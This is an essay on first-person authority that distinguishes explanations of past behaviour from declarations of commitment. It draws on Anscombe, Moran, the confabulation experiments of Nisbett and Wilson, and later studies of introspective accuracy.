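# Explaining past behaviour and declaring a commitment: what authority a person's word has

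## How does explaining a past act differ from declaring a commitment?

First-person authority is the special standing that people normally give to what others say about their own minds. If a colleague says that she is dreading a meeting, or that she means to leave at five, her listeners ordinarily accept it, though they would not accept a stranger's claims about her on the same terms. In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, the philosopher Victoria McGeer describes this standing as a default presumption that what a speaker says about her own attitudes is true, provided she is sane, sincere and not deeply distracted. Contrary behaviour alone does not overturn the presumption. Listeners also need some account of how she came to be wrong about herself. Since the 1970s, psychologists have seemed to supply such an account for nearly everybody, because their experiments suggest that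 people often sincerely give false explanations of why they acted. It is disputed whether someone who is unreliable about the causes of her behaviour also loses her authority when she says what she intends, endorses or stands for.

Suppose Maya says, "I kept scrolling last night because I was stressed," and then, "I am cutting my phone use to an hour a day." Both statements are sincere and about herself, but they differ in what would show them to be wrong.

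Whether Maya's explanation of her scrolling is true depends on what happened last night. It is true if she was stressed and the stress kept her scrolling, but not if a feed that reloads itself would have kept her up just as late on a calm evening. She can remember the stress correctly and still be mistaken about its effect. A flatmate may even be better able to judge the cause if they have noticed, as Maya may not have, that she scrolls until one in the morning after good and bad days alike.

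Maya's one-hour statement sets a standard for the days to come, which her conduct can meet or miss, and nothing about last night makes it true or false. If she spends three hours on the phone on Thursday, she has fallen short of what she said but has not misdescribed anything. The statement can still misrepresent a fact, however. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) lists two ways in which an expression of intention can be false: the speaker may be lying, or she may fail to carry the intention out. If Maya is lying, she misrepresents her state of mind at breakfast.

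The wording of a statement does not always show which sort it is. "I'll be under an hour a day this week" could be a resolution or a forecast. Anscombe separates the two by the justification, if any, that the speaker would give. If Maya mentions a long flight and a broken charger, she is estimating. If she says that she wants to sleep properly, she is expressing an intention. Hubbs (2016) explains in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands* that reasons of this second kind bear on what it would be good to bring about, not on what is likely. Anscombe allows that a person may intend not to do something and still believe that she will do it, as someone might when she swears off her phone for the fourth time.

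### The shopping list

In Anscombe's best-known illustration, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may match word for word. Suppose both lists include "butter" but the basket contains margarine. The detective's record is wrong, and he corrects it by crossing out "butter". The shopper cannot correct his mistake by changing his list, because the mistake was in what he bought. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its account of the example. The term refers to whether the words or the world should change when the two don't match.

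Maya's explanation of her scrolling is like the detective's list, and her one-hour limit is like the shopper's. Anscombe took the underlying idea from Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil, who distinguished mistakes of performance from mistakes of judgment. Hubbs shows how much Anscombe relies on comparing intentions with commands. If the shopper's wife had written the list, it would be an order, and it would stand in the same relation to the basket. Propositions have conditions for being true, whereas orders have conditions for being carried out. A soldier may try to obey an order and fail, or may refuse, but only the soldier who tries makes a mistake of performance. Similarly, Maya can overrun her hour while still meaning to keep to it, or she can give up the plan.

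The shopper can change his list too, but if he sees the price of butter and writes "margarine" instead, he is making a new plan, while the detective was correcting an old record. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose that Maya, two hours over her limit on Thursday night, announces that from now on the limit is three hours. She has changed her standard, but she has still missed the one she had. If she announces instead that three hours was what she meant all along, she is making a false claim about the past.

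Anscombe points out that the comparison with commands is limited because, in her view, an agent's description of what she is intentionally doing is knowledge, and an order is not. Maya is instructing herself, but she is also telling the people at breakfast what to expect from her, and they may plan around it. Her declaration, like her explanation, therefore raises the question of how far they should take her word.

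### The main terms

A causal report is a statement about what produced one's own act or attitude, such as Maya's remark about stress. Whether such a report is true depends on what happened, not on the speaker's sincerity.

Confabulation is harder to define. Coltheart and Turner (2009), in *Confabulation and delusion*, use the word when someone is asked a question, typically about why she did or believes something, and does not know or cannot access the answer. Instead of admitting that she does not know, she offers an answer, with no intention to deceive.

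That definition doesn't require the answer to be false. German neurologists first used the term in the early 1900s for the false memory reports of amnesic patients, but Hirstein (2009), in the *Introduction* to the volume containing Coltheart and Turner's chapter, argues that falsity is a poor test of confabulation. If a patient names the wrong day of the week four times in a row and then says "Tuesday" on a Tuesday, a doctor may still want to call that answer a confabulation. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, discusses a similar case, in which a patient with no access to the facts of his own life happens to give his correct age. Hirstein holds that such answers are faulty because they are ill-grounded, while Bernecker, writing about memory, attributes the fault to their causal history. On either account, Maya could confabulate and be right, for example if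 stress did keep her scrolling but she said so only because that is what people usually say. A false explanation that she reached on good evidence would be an ordinary mistake, not a confabulation.

An avowal is a statement of one's own attitude that the speaker makes by considering the object of the attitude and endorsing it, without consulting evidence about herself. *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004) gives this definition and ties it to what Moran calls transparency, meaning that the speaker answers "Do I believe this?" by asking "Is this true?" If someone asks Maya whether she thinks phones spoil sleep, she thinks about phones and sleep and does not review her past remarks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) records a wider use that includes utterances such as "I'm in pain". The narrower sense excludes these because a person does not endorse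 her pains.

A declaration of commitment is a statement by which a person takes on an intention, a policy or a value and becomes answerable for it. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Annalisa Coliva compares such statements to promising, since saying "I promise" creates a promise. Coliva extends the comparison to sincere statements of belief, and to that extent avowals and declarations overlap. In practice, a listener can still fault the speaker on different grounds, mainly for ignoring contrary evidence if she stated a belief, and mainly for what she went on to do if she stated an intention.

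Evidential authority is the authority a person has as a reliable source of facts about herself. It comes in degrees, and Maya's flatmate may have more of it than Maya does about Maya's late-night scrolling. A person can also speak about herself purely as an observer, for instance when she concludes from how she has just behaved that she must be angry with a friend. McGeer points out that such a claim has the same standing as anyone else's claim about her.

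Agential authority is the standing a person has to say what she believes, intends or endorses because it is up to her to settle these things. Moran bases his theory of self-knowledge on this kind of authority, and denies that someone declaring a belief speaks as an "expert witness" to psychological facts. In McGeer's comparison, a passenger may see perfectly well where the car is going but does not know it in the way the driver does.

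### From misreported causes to lost authority

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In the study that later writers cite most often, shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings said they preferred their pair for its quality. In a short essay with the same title, Nisbett (2006) more bluntly called people very unreliable informants about why they behaved as they did.

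Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, note that many writers seem to agree that if confabulation were widespread in everyday life, it would seriously undermine first-person authority. These writers rarely spell out their reasoning, but it can be roughly reconstructed as follows.

Premise 1: People often misreport why they act, sincerely and without noticing.

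Premise 2: People who often misreport why they act are not reliable sources about their own minds.

Premise 3: A person's word about her own mind deserves special standing only if she is a reliable source about it.

Conclusion: People's word about themselves deserves no special standing.

The argument has some force, because listeners who want to overrule a speaker about her own mind need to explain how she went wrong, and the experiments seem to offer an explanation that fits everybody. But two of the steps need more support than they usually get. One is premise 2, which moves from the causes of behaviour to the whole mind. Wilson narrowed the claim in 2002. The Stanford entry quotes his concession that people have privileged access to the actual causes of a response when the conscious self causes it, and that the 1977 argument was wrong about such cases.

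Premise 3 may use the word "authority" in two senses. If special standing means evidential authority, the premise is close to a truism, because nobody should defer to an unreliable witness merely for being a witness. If it means agential authority, the premise is open to dispute. A town council that has misunderstood what caused last year's accidents may set a foolish speed limit, but it still has the authority to set one. Maya's standing to decide on an hour a day might be similar. If so, the argument would establish a loss of evidential authority but assume, without support, a loss of agential authority too.

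Whether the argument equivocates in this way is still to be shown, and a defender could reply. Perhaps a person must know a fair amount about herself before she can settle anything, as a council must know which roads are its own. Or perhaps the unnoticed influences that shaped Maya's scrolling last night also shape her resolution this morning, so that her declaration is less up to her than she supposes. Strijbos and de Bruin raise a version of this second objection against Moran. On their reading, many of the experiments interfere with the deliberation that produces avowals.

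### Statements that do both

In ordinary talk, people seldom keep explanation and commitment apart. Maya might say of her phone, "I want to quit because it makes me anxious." She is making a causal claim, that the phone makes her anxious, which a few weeks without it could test. She is also declaring that she wants to quit and counts the anxiety as a reason for quitting. A listener may take her to mean, in addition, that anxiety caused her wish to quit, when she actually picked up the wish from a friend who had just deleted everything.

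The trouble comes from the word "because", which Anscombe discusses at length in the early sections of *Intention*. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause. "I killed him because he killed my brother" gives a motive, revenge, and on Anscombe's view a motive is not a cause. She grants that the line between a cause and a reason is not always sharp, as when someone puts a thing down "because he told me to". Maya's remark about stress is also ambiguous. She may mean that stress wore down her self-control, which would be a cause, or that she scrolled to calm down, which would be an aim. On either reading she is talking about last night and could be wrong, but different evidence would count against her in each case.

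A listener can therefore accept one part of a mixed statement and correct another. Suppose Maya keeps a diary for a month and finds that her anxious evenings follow afternoon coffee, whether or not she has been on her phone. Her friends can now tell her that she was wrong about the cause. The finding removes the reason she gave for wanting to quit, but it doesn't show that she never wanted to. She might change her mind, or she might still want to quit to get her evenings back, and nobody can tell which from the diary.

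## What did the confabulation experiments find?

Maya's diary allowed her explanation to be checked against a month of evenings. Nisbett and Wilson ran a similar but quicker test on strangers. They changed one feature of a situation for some people but not others, checked whether the change affected what people did, and then asked them what had influenced them. If the feature had an effect that nobody mentioned, or had no effect but people insisted that it did, the reports were faulty.

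Other psychologists had already suggested that people cannot observe their own thinking, but Nisbett and Wilson objected that this rested on research into perception and memory. People usually have no idea how they recall their mother's maiden name, and say so, but they answer fluently when asked why they took a job or dislike a neighbour. In their 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson tried to find out whether these fluent answers were any better informed.

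### The experiments

Interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson give knit, sheerness and weave as examples of features that sound like good reasons for liking a pair. When the interviewers asked whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad. A survey of 378 people also found a preference for the right-hand end, using four nightgowns that did differ.

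The researchers discovered the position effect by accident, after failing to influence people through the smell of the garments. Such failures were typical. The researchers admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but their own guesses about what would matter were no better than the participants' reports.

In another experiment, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, some of which were chosen to make particular answers more likely later. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to prompt "Tide" when the experimenters asked for the name of a detergent. On average, the cues doubled the frequency of target answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters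 suggested that the words had affected them, about a third agreed that they probably had, but for some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the cues could have influenced.

Students in a third experiment reversed cause and effect when they explained their opinion of a teacher. They watched an interview with a college teacher with a European accent, who was warm and enthusiastic in one version and cold and rigid in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent stayed essentially the same. Most of those who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and a majority of the others found them irritating. The students denied that their opinion of the man had affected their ratings of these traits. Those who had seen the cold version said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less.

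People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moved the readers were, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the passage's impact. In a film study, 55 per cent of the viewers who heard a power saw during the film said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although it had not. Most viewers of a badly focused film correctly said that the focus had made no difference, which was the one case of reasonably good accuracy in the series.

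### Where the explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own behaviour and reactions by judging what would plausibly have caused them. Suppose someone says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have started from a general theory that people enjoy parties when they like the guests, and then checked that his worst enemies had not been there. Most such theories come from the surrounding culture, and many are true. On this account, people reach correct explanations in the same way as incorrect ones, which arise when they apply a theory to an occasion it doesn't fit.

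If people use shared theories to explain themselves, as this account holds, an outsider with the same theories should do equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and then said how each detail had affected each rating. A second group, the observers, read only one-line descriptions of the details and said how each would affect their own ratings.

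For judgements of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports closely matched the real effects, with a correlation of .94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The observers' correlation was .98. For judgements of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the readers' correlations were −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-observation only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Johansson and colleagues (2006) explain in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that if the people themselves were consistently more accurate than observers, this would point to a privileged source of information.

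Maya's remark about stress is very like the explanations in an earlier experiment by Storms and Nisbett. They gave insomniacs a dummy pill and told some of them it would make them alert and restless. These people reported falling asleep 28 per cent faster than before, presumably because they now blamed their restlessness on the pill instead of their worries. Their own explanation was that an exam was over or a problem with a girlfriend had cleared up, and they insisted they had not thought about the pill. When interviewers asked about their insomnia in general, the insomniacs cited stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked hot bedrooms, late cigarettes and irregular hours. Such explanations are hard to dislodge because an insomniac can always find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well during a crisis, he can say the stress wore him out.

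### A patient and a shovel

Some of the evidence comes from people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. After the operation, an experimenter can show a picture to only one hemisphere. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the best-known case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of a patient, P.S., and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to choose matching pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, pointed to a shovel.

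When they asked him why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had seen the claw but not the snow. He could also see where his left hand was pointing, so he put together a sensible story from what he had seen.

This case is clearer than the stockings study because the experimenters knew what had prompted P.S.'s choice on this occasion. But surgery had cut the route by which that information would normally travel. His case shows that a person can explain himself fluently without the relevant information, but a single case can't show how often people with intact brains lack it.

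### Contents and processes

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish the contents of a mind from the processes that produce them. A person knows many private facts, such as what she is attending to, what she feels in her body and what has happened to her. Nearly all psychologists and philosophers would say that she also knows her emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. But she may be unable to observe how a stimulus led to her response. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that people confuse contents with processes because the intermediate results of a process feel like the process itself. An acquaintance told them that he knew exactly how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname. He had reported that one memory led to another, but not how he retrieved either.

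The paper that supposedly discredits people's word about themselves mentions in passing that people know their own plans comparatively well. This exception covers Maya's statement that she means to cut her phone use, though it implies only that she knows her plans better than her flatmate does.

Some of the evidence in the same paper does not fit the distinction, however. Valins and Ray played fake heartbeats to people who feared snakes, so that their hearts seemed to stay calm while they looked at pictures of snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but did not report being any less afraid. If their fear had fallen, as the experimenters supposed, they failed to report a mental content. But they may have been just as frightened and acted more bravely.

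Goethals and Reckman studied opinions about busing, the policy of transporting pupils between districts to integrate schools. They recorded what high school students thought, and a week or two later put them in discussion groups with a fellow student who secretly worked for the experimenters and had prepared persuasive arguments. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up against it. They then recalled having been against it all along, even though the experimenters had warned them that they would check. They may have reported their new opinion accurately, but they had forgotten their earlier one and had no sense of having changed their minds.

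### Objections

One complaint about the stockings experiment is that the pairs were all the same, so whatever reason a shopper gave for choosing one was bound to be wrong. A philosopher's commentary, printed in the same journal issue as Newell and Shanks's (2014) critical review of this research, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, calls the set-up "a virtual invitation to confabulation". Inferring from this that people misreport the reasons they do have would be like testing colour vision in the dark. A fair test needs someone who has a reason and an experimenter who knows what it is, which is difficult to arrange. The complaint is a good one against the stockings experiment but has less force against the study of the teacher. His manner gave the students a good reason to dislike him, and they still got the direction of influence wrong.

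Newell and Shanks raise a different problem, which they credit to Smith and Miller (1978). Shoppers usually inspect goods from left to right. Suppose they prefer each new pair to the last unless it is worse. If the pairs are identical, they will choose the one furthest to the right. Position would then matter only because it fixes the order of inspection, and the shoppers would be correct to deny that it influenced them and to say that they were judging quality. Similarly, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one is not unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that a habit of shopping around might explain the effect, but they did not ask people whether they had compared the pairs in sequence.

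In their reply, *Restrictive and dynamic conceptions of the unconscious*, Ingram and Prochownik (2014) call this distinction between immediate and remote causes a weak point and deny that it rules out unconscious influences. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept many of the criticisms of method but think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence on the other side. In the case of the stockings, the proposed rule supports only part of what the shoppers said. Under that rule, a shopper judges whether a pair is no worse than the one before, but a shopper who praised the superior weave of her pair was claiming that it was better, and she may have been wrong about that even if she was right about position.

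*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) takes the defence further, arguing that the proper target of introspection is the process of deciding, not the causes of the decision. This may defend introspection, but it does not support Maya's remark about stress, which is a claim about causes.

The third difficulty is that most of these experiments compare groups, while each explanation comes from one person. Of every hundred students who had memorised the relevant word pair, roughly twenty gave the target answer, and about ten of those would have given it anyway, but nobody can tell which ten. "My mother uses Tide" could therefore be the whole truth for some of the students who said it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their stimuli may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so people may have been right to say something else mattered more. The correlations from the job-applicant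 study have a related weakness, because each compares group averages for only five details. Later experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend a choice that the experimenter has secretly swapped, avoid this problem by making the answer false for the particular person who gives it.

Finally, Nisbett and Wilson asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, and they accept that people might do better if they were trained to watch their thinking or interrupted in the middle of it. Newell and Shanks describe a study by Lagnado and colleagues (2006) that came closer to these conditions. People learning to make predictions from several clues rated, on every trial, how much they had relied on each clue. Their ratings agreed well with the reliance the researchers calculated from the predictions, and a further experiment indicated that giving the ratings did not change how well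 people performed.

The form of the question matters as well as its timing. In one older study, 13 stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to various facts about a share, and their stated weights had a correlation of only .34 with the weights implied by their decisions. Harries and colleagues instead showed each doctor bar charts of 12 prescribing policies, including the doctor's own from ten months earlier. The doctors put their own chart among their top three 48 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent expected by chance. It seems some people can recognise how they decide although they cannot describe it well.

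### Where people were accurate

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably the most careful recent test. In one group, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, described in a table by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Another group chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature and said whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as considering only one feature.

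The researchers worked out the answers independently by fitting mathematical models to the choices. In the fullest model, the value of a home is the sum of its scores on the nine features, each multiplied by a weight for how much the person values that feature. The shortcuts simplify this sum. For example, someone who decides by size alone gives size a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0. Only 40 per cent of participants seemed to use the full model. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody did, which may have made some truthful reports look mistaken.

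People knew their own weights well. The correlation between a participant's stated weights and the modelled ones averaged .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives .40 to .70 as the usual range in such research. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still .75 and .82. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was .44, and only three guessed .80 or higher.

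People were worse at describing their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified the whole combination of shortcuts they had or had not used. This is well above the one in six expected by chance, but more than half got some part wrong.

Morris and colleagues also repeated the comparison with observers who saw all the choices that one participant had made and were paid for accurate answers about how that person had decided. The participants' own answers were still more accurate. For homes, their stated weights accounted for about twice as much of the variation in the modelled weights as the observers' answers did, and for films about five times as much. If participants were only applying theories that everyone shares, the observers should have been as accurate. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which Morris and colleagues take as evidence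 against the idea that participants were using private theories, such as "I'm someone who would hate a small home".

These findings don't show that the shoppers knew why they picked the right-hand stockings. The nine features were all ones a sensible person would consider, they were set out in a table, and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. The researchers also shuffled the order of the two homes, so a preference for one side of the screen would not have appeared among the weights. Someone could know how much she cared about the kitchen without knowing that the page layout had affected her. Morris and colleagues propose testing whether people can detect the influence of subtle visual cues.

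Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict who would be accurate. A listener therefore cannot rely on a speaker's confidence that she knows herself.

The wording of the question may partly explain why people did so well. A participant asked how much she had cared about size could have thought about what matters in a home, without trying to remember anything about the previous hour. If she had chosen by what mattered to her, she would still have got the right answer. Answering this way is closer to how people make avowals than looking back and observing is, and the experiment can't show which of the two participants did.

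### What the experimenters did not ask

All of these reports were about past behaviour, and most participants had little at stake in them. The main exception is Latané and Darley's work on emergencies, which found that people who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure were less likely to help the more bystanders there were. Afterwards, the participants firmly denied that the presence of others had affected them, however the researchers phrased the question.

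The experimenters were much less interested in what people stood by or meant to do. Nisbett and Wilson do not report asking any shopper whether she still preferred her stockings after hearing about the position effect. In one of their experiments, 75 students predicted how much electric shock they would accept. The researchers wanted to know whether a reassuring phrase had altered these predictions, and did not compare the predictions with what the students went on to do. Morris and colleagues asked participants which strategies a person should use, which is close to asking which ones they endorse, but left the answers out of their analysis.

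| Subject of the statement | What the experimenters asked | What they checked it against |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of a past choice | Why shoppers picked a pair of stockings | How often people chose each position |
| Cause of a past judgment | Whether liking a teacher had affected ratings of his accent | Ratings by students who saw him behave differently |
| Weights in 100 past choices | How much each feature of a home or film had counted | A model fitted to the choices |
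| Past opinion | What students used to think about busing | Their answers a week or two earlier |
| Present feeling | How afraid people were of snakes | How close they went to a boa constrictor |
| Intention | Nothing | Nothing |
| Endorsement | Which strategies a person should use | Nothing |
| Later conduct | How much shock students would accept | Nothing |

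## In what sense is it up to a person what she thinks?

A woman who is asked what she values in a home may answer correctly by thinking about homes rather than about herself. In Richard Moran's theory of self-knowledge, she can do this because, within limits, what she thinks is up to her. If he is right, she might speak with authority about what she believes or intends even if she can't reliably explain how she came to believe or intend it.

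### Deliberative and theoretical questions

Suppose Maya says of her summer holiday, "I don't know what I want." She may suspect that she has a wish she is hiding from herself, in which case she needs to find out something about herself. Or she may not have made up her mind, in which case there is no wish to find out about yet. She then needs to think about beaches and train fares, and once she has settled on the coast, she will have a wish she did not have before.

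Moran calls a question about oneself theoretical if a discovery would answer it, and deliberative if answering it takes a decision or commitment. "What was I about to do?" is theoretical, and "What am I going to do now?" is deliberative. The same wording often fits both kinds of question, especially when people talk about feelings. "I don't know how I feel about that" usually means that the speaker doesn't know what to feel. But a man who thought he had no feelings for a woman, and then notices that he is jealous whenever she talks to other people, may use those words to ask what he already feels.

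Moran doesn't object to theoretical questions themselves, but he thinks something goes wrong when a person asks only those. Goethe's Young Werther observes his own moods subtly but takes little interest in whether what they are about gives him any reason for them. Moran expects such a person's emotions to be badly suited to his situation, or stuck.

### Why it is legitimate to look at the world

Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, traces Moran's idea of transparency to the philosopher Gareth Evans. Evans pointed out that to answer whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he has to consider the same facts as he would to answer whether there will be one.

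It is not obvious why a person can answer a question about what she believes by considering the facts the belief is about. Suppose a friend asks Maya whether she believes that her neighbours own a dog. Barking through the wall is evidence that they do, but it is not in itself evidence about what Maya believes. They could own a dog without her believing it, perhaps because she is out all day or thinks the noise comes from a television, and she could believe it when they have none. If she answers by thinking about whether the neighbours own a dog, she seems to have changed the subject.

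Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, answers this difficulty as follows. When Maya weighs the evidence and concludes that the neighbours have a dog, she normally thereby believes it. She needs no further step to turn the conclusion into a belief, as she would if she were trying to convince somebody else. So if her reasons determine what she believes about the dog, she can find out what she believes by considering those reasons. If something else determines it, she may learn what she ought to believe by thinking about the dog, but not what she does believe.

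Anyone who reasons has to make the favourable assumption most of the time. If Maya finished weighing the evidence and still had to wait and see what she believed, it would be hard to say what she had been doing, since she was weighing it to make up her mind. But the assumption can be false in a particular case, and Moran accepts that she then loses her authority. He holds that transparency, authority and the ability to speak about oneself without evidence are either all present or all absent.

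Moran's condition concerns what determines Maya's belief. It does not require her to explain correctly how she came to hold it, which is what Nisbett and Wilson asked of the people in their experiments. Still, someone who is wrong about what influenced her may also be wrong to assume that her reasons determined her belief, so the condition does not by itself make their evidence irrelevant to her.

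On this theory, a person's beliefs are "up to her" in the sense that they depend on her view of the reasons for them. Moran denies that anyone can adopt a belief at will. Someone who sees cups on her kitchen table can't help believing they are there, because she has every reason to trust her eyes. If an experimenter had warned her that she would see things that weren't there, she might well have withheld the belief.

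Moran claims that if Maya concludes that the neighbours have a dog and then asks herself what she believes, she may take that conclusion as the answer. He does not claim that deliberating makes people aware of their beliefs. Maya could reach her conclusion and go back to her book without thinking about her own mind.

When she answers in this way, she avows her belief. Moran contrasts avowal with attribution, in which a person ascribes an attitude to herself from evidence, as she might ascribe it to a stranger. He compares this contrast to two ways of moving an arm. Usually a person just moves it, and can do so with her eyes shut. If the arm is paralysed, she can lift it with her other hand, but then she has to watch what she is doing, and she moves the arm much as she would move someone else's.

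### The analysand, the perfect self-observer and the gambler

Moran's main example of attribution is a woman in psychoanalysis. After going over what she says, does and feels with her analyst, she accepts that she feels betrayed by a man in her life. She can report this attitude but cannot avow it, because when she thinks about the man himself and asks whether he betrayed her, she answers that he did not, or that she can't tell.

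If the analyst points out that the man did nothing wrong, the analysand could agree but say that this has no bearing on what she feels, since the evidence that she feels betrayed is as strong as before. Someone with an ordinary belief couldn't respond this way. If Maya learns that the barking came from a television, she stops believing there is a dog. The analysand's sense of betrayal no longer depends on her view of the facts, so no further evidence about herself will bring her closer to avowing it.

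Unlike most people, however, she has to work from evidence and does not endorse what she finds. To see what difference endorsement makes on its own, Moran imagines someone who lacks only that. Heal (2004) describes this person as making extremely reliable psychoanalytic-style diagnoses of herself without conscious thought. Moran allows her complete certainty, and access to dreams and passing thoughts that nobody else could observe. As a perfect self-observer, she is always right when she says that she feels betrayed.

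But she still cannot speak for the feeling. Her announcement leaves open whether she thinks anyone betrayed her, just as a telepath's report that a stranger feels betrayed would leave open whether the telepath thinks anyone betrayed him. Moran makes a similar point with Wittgenstein's remark that people say "I hope you'll come" and not "I believe I hope you'll come". Even if a host who said the second added that she was certain of it, she would be describing herself accurately when her guest wanted her to express a hope.

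Moran concludes that first-person authority involves both epistemic immediacy and endorsement, which usually go together. Epistemic immediacy is the ability to say what one thinks without observing oneself or inferring anything. When a person endorses an attitude, her statement about it is also a claim about its object, for instance that the man did betray her. The perfect self-observer has full immediacy but does not endorse the attitudes she reports.

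This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that a person's word has special standing only because it is reliable. The case of the perfect self-observer shows that someone can be an excellent source of facts about herself and still lack the authority to speak for her attitudes. The argument is less help with confabulation, because the people in the experiments were poor sources, at least about causes, and the case does not show that a poor source can have that authority. To show that, Moran has to rely on his account of deliberation.

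His third case, which he takes from Jean-Paul Sartre, is a gambler who has sincerely resolved to give up gambling. When the gambler comes near the gaming tables, he expects his resolution to hold him back, like a wall he put up the day before, but finds only the memory of having decided. He knows what he resolved without needing evidence. His mistake is to treat the resolution as a fact about himself from which he could predict that he will stay away.

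If he has kept such resolutions before, his resolution to quit gives his wife some reason to expect that he will. But it gives her that reason only if he still stands by it, and he now has to decide whether to do so. He would do better to think about his debts. If he finds his reasons for quitting inadequate and looks to his own psychology for support, he has already weakened the resolution he hoped to rely on.

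Moran compares this to a person who tosses a coin to decide whether to take a job. It comes up heads, which means yes, and she tosses it again to make sure. The second toss can't confirm the first. It shows only that she had not committed herself to the result, and gives her some reason to doubt that she will commit herself to the next.

None of this allows the gambler to ignore his past. Suppose Maya swears off her phone for the fourth time. She could tell her friends to ignore her record because this is a fresh start. Or she could say that whether she will succeed is an empirical matter and that they know the odds as well as she does. Following Sartre, Moran regards both replies as evasions, since in the first she denies the facts about herself and in the second she uses them to predict what she is supposed to be deciding. He notes that people easily slide into such forecasting. Someone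 who is sure that she will give in at some point may decide to do so now, in a controlled way, and each such lapse is further evidence that her decisions have little effect on what she does.

### One kind of belief or two

The philosopher Georges Rey distinguished "central" attitudes, which explain what a person does, from "avowed" attitudes, which she explicitly endorses. He compared psychological terms such as "belief" to the word "jade", which people apply to two different stones. On this view, the analysand centrally believes that the man betrayed her and avowedly believes that he did not.

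If Rey were right, psychologists' experiments on the causes of behaviour would be about central attitudes. They would pose little threat to declarations, and people could keep their authority over their avowed attitudes.

Moran accepts that people can learn of their attitudes in two ways but denies that they have two kinds of attitude. His main reason is that this division removes the conflict it was meant to describe. The analysand is in trouble because she both believes and denies the same thing. If her belief and her denial were states of different types, both could be fine, and nobody could say what was wrong with her. She might then calmly say, "I believe he betrayed me, but he didn't." But that sounds absurd. It is an instance of Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Another is "It's raining, but I don't believe it," which sounds absurd even though both halves could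 be true.

Moran also points out that avowing is itself behaviour. If central attitudes are whatever explains a person's behaviour, her avowals are part of the evidence for them, so the two kinds of attitude could never be entirely separate.

He concludes that "believe" means the same in an avowal as in a diagnosis. This is a problem for anyone who wants declarations to be immune to evidence. A person who avows a belief does not consult evidence about herself, but such evidence can still count against what she says. Suppose Maya has changed her mind every week about whether the flat is worth the rent, and her flatmates have to decide about the lease. They may fairly ask her to take that record into account before she tells them what she thinks. The same goes for intentions. When Anscombe's man says that he is going to bed at midnight, his listeners may have grounds for doubting that he will.

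### Belief

Belief is Moran's clearest case, but most people have never deliberated about their views on food, religion or their neighbours. Moran quotes Heal's objection that "to a considerable extent we have our minds formed for us" by factors beyond our control.

Moran agrees that most beliefs either never come to consciousness or do so from nobody knows where, and that people would have far too few to get by on if they had to reason their way to each one. He claims only that a person can sometimes settle what she believes by assessing the reasons for it, an ability he calls "partial, fragile, and imperfect". He compares transparency to the avoidance of contradiction. People do contradict themselves, but someone who discovers a contradiction in her beliefs has to respond to it, even if only by becoming less confident, because beliefs purport to represent the world.

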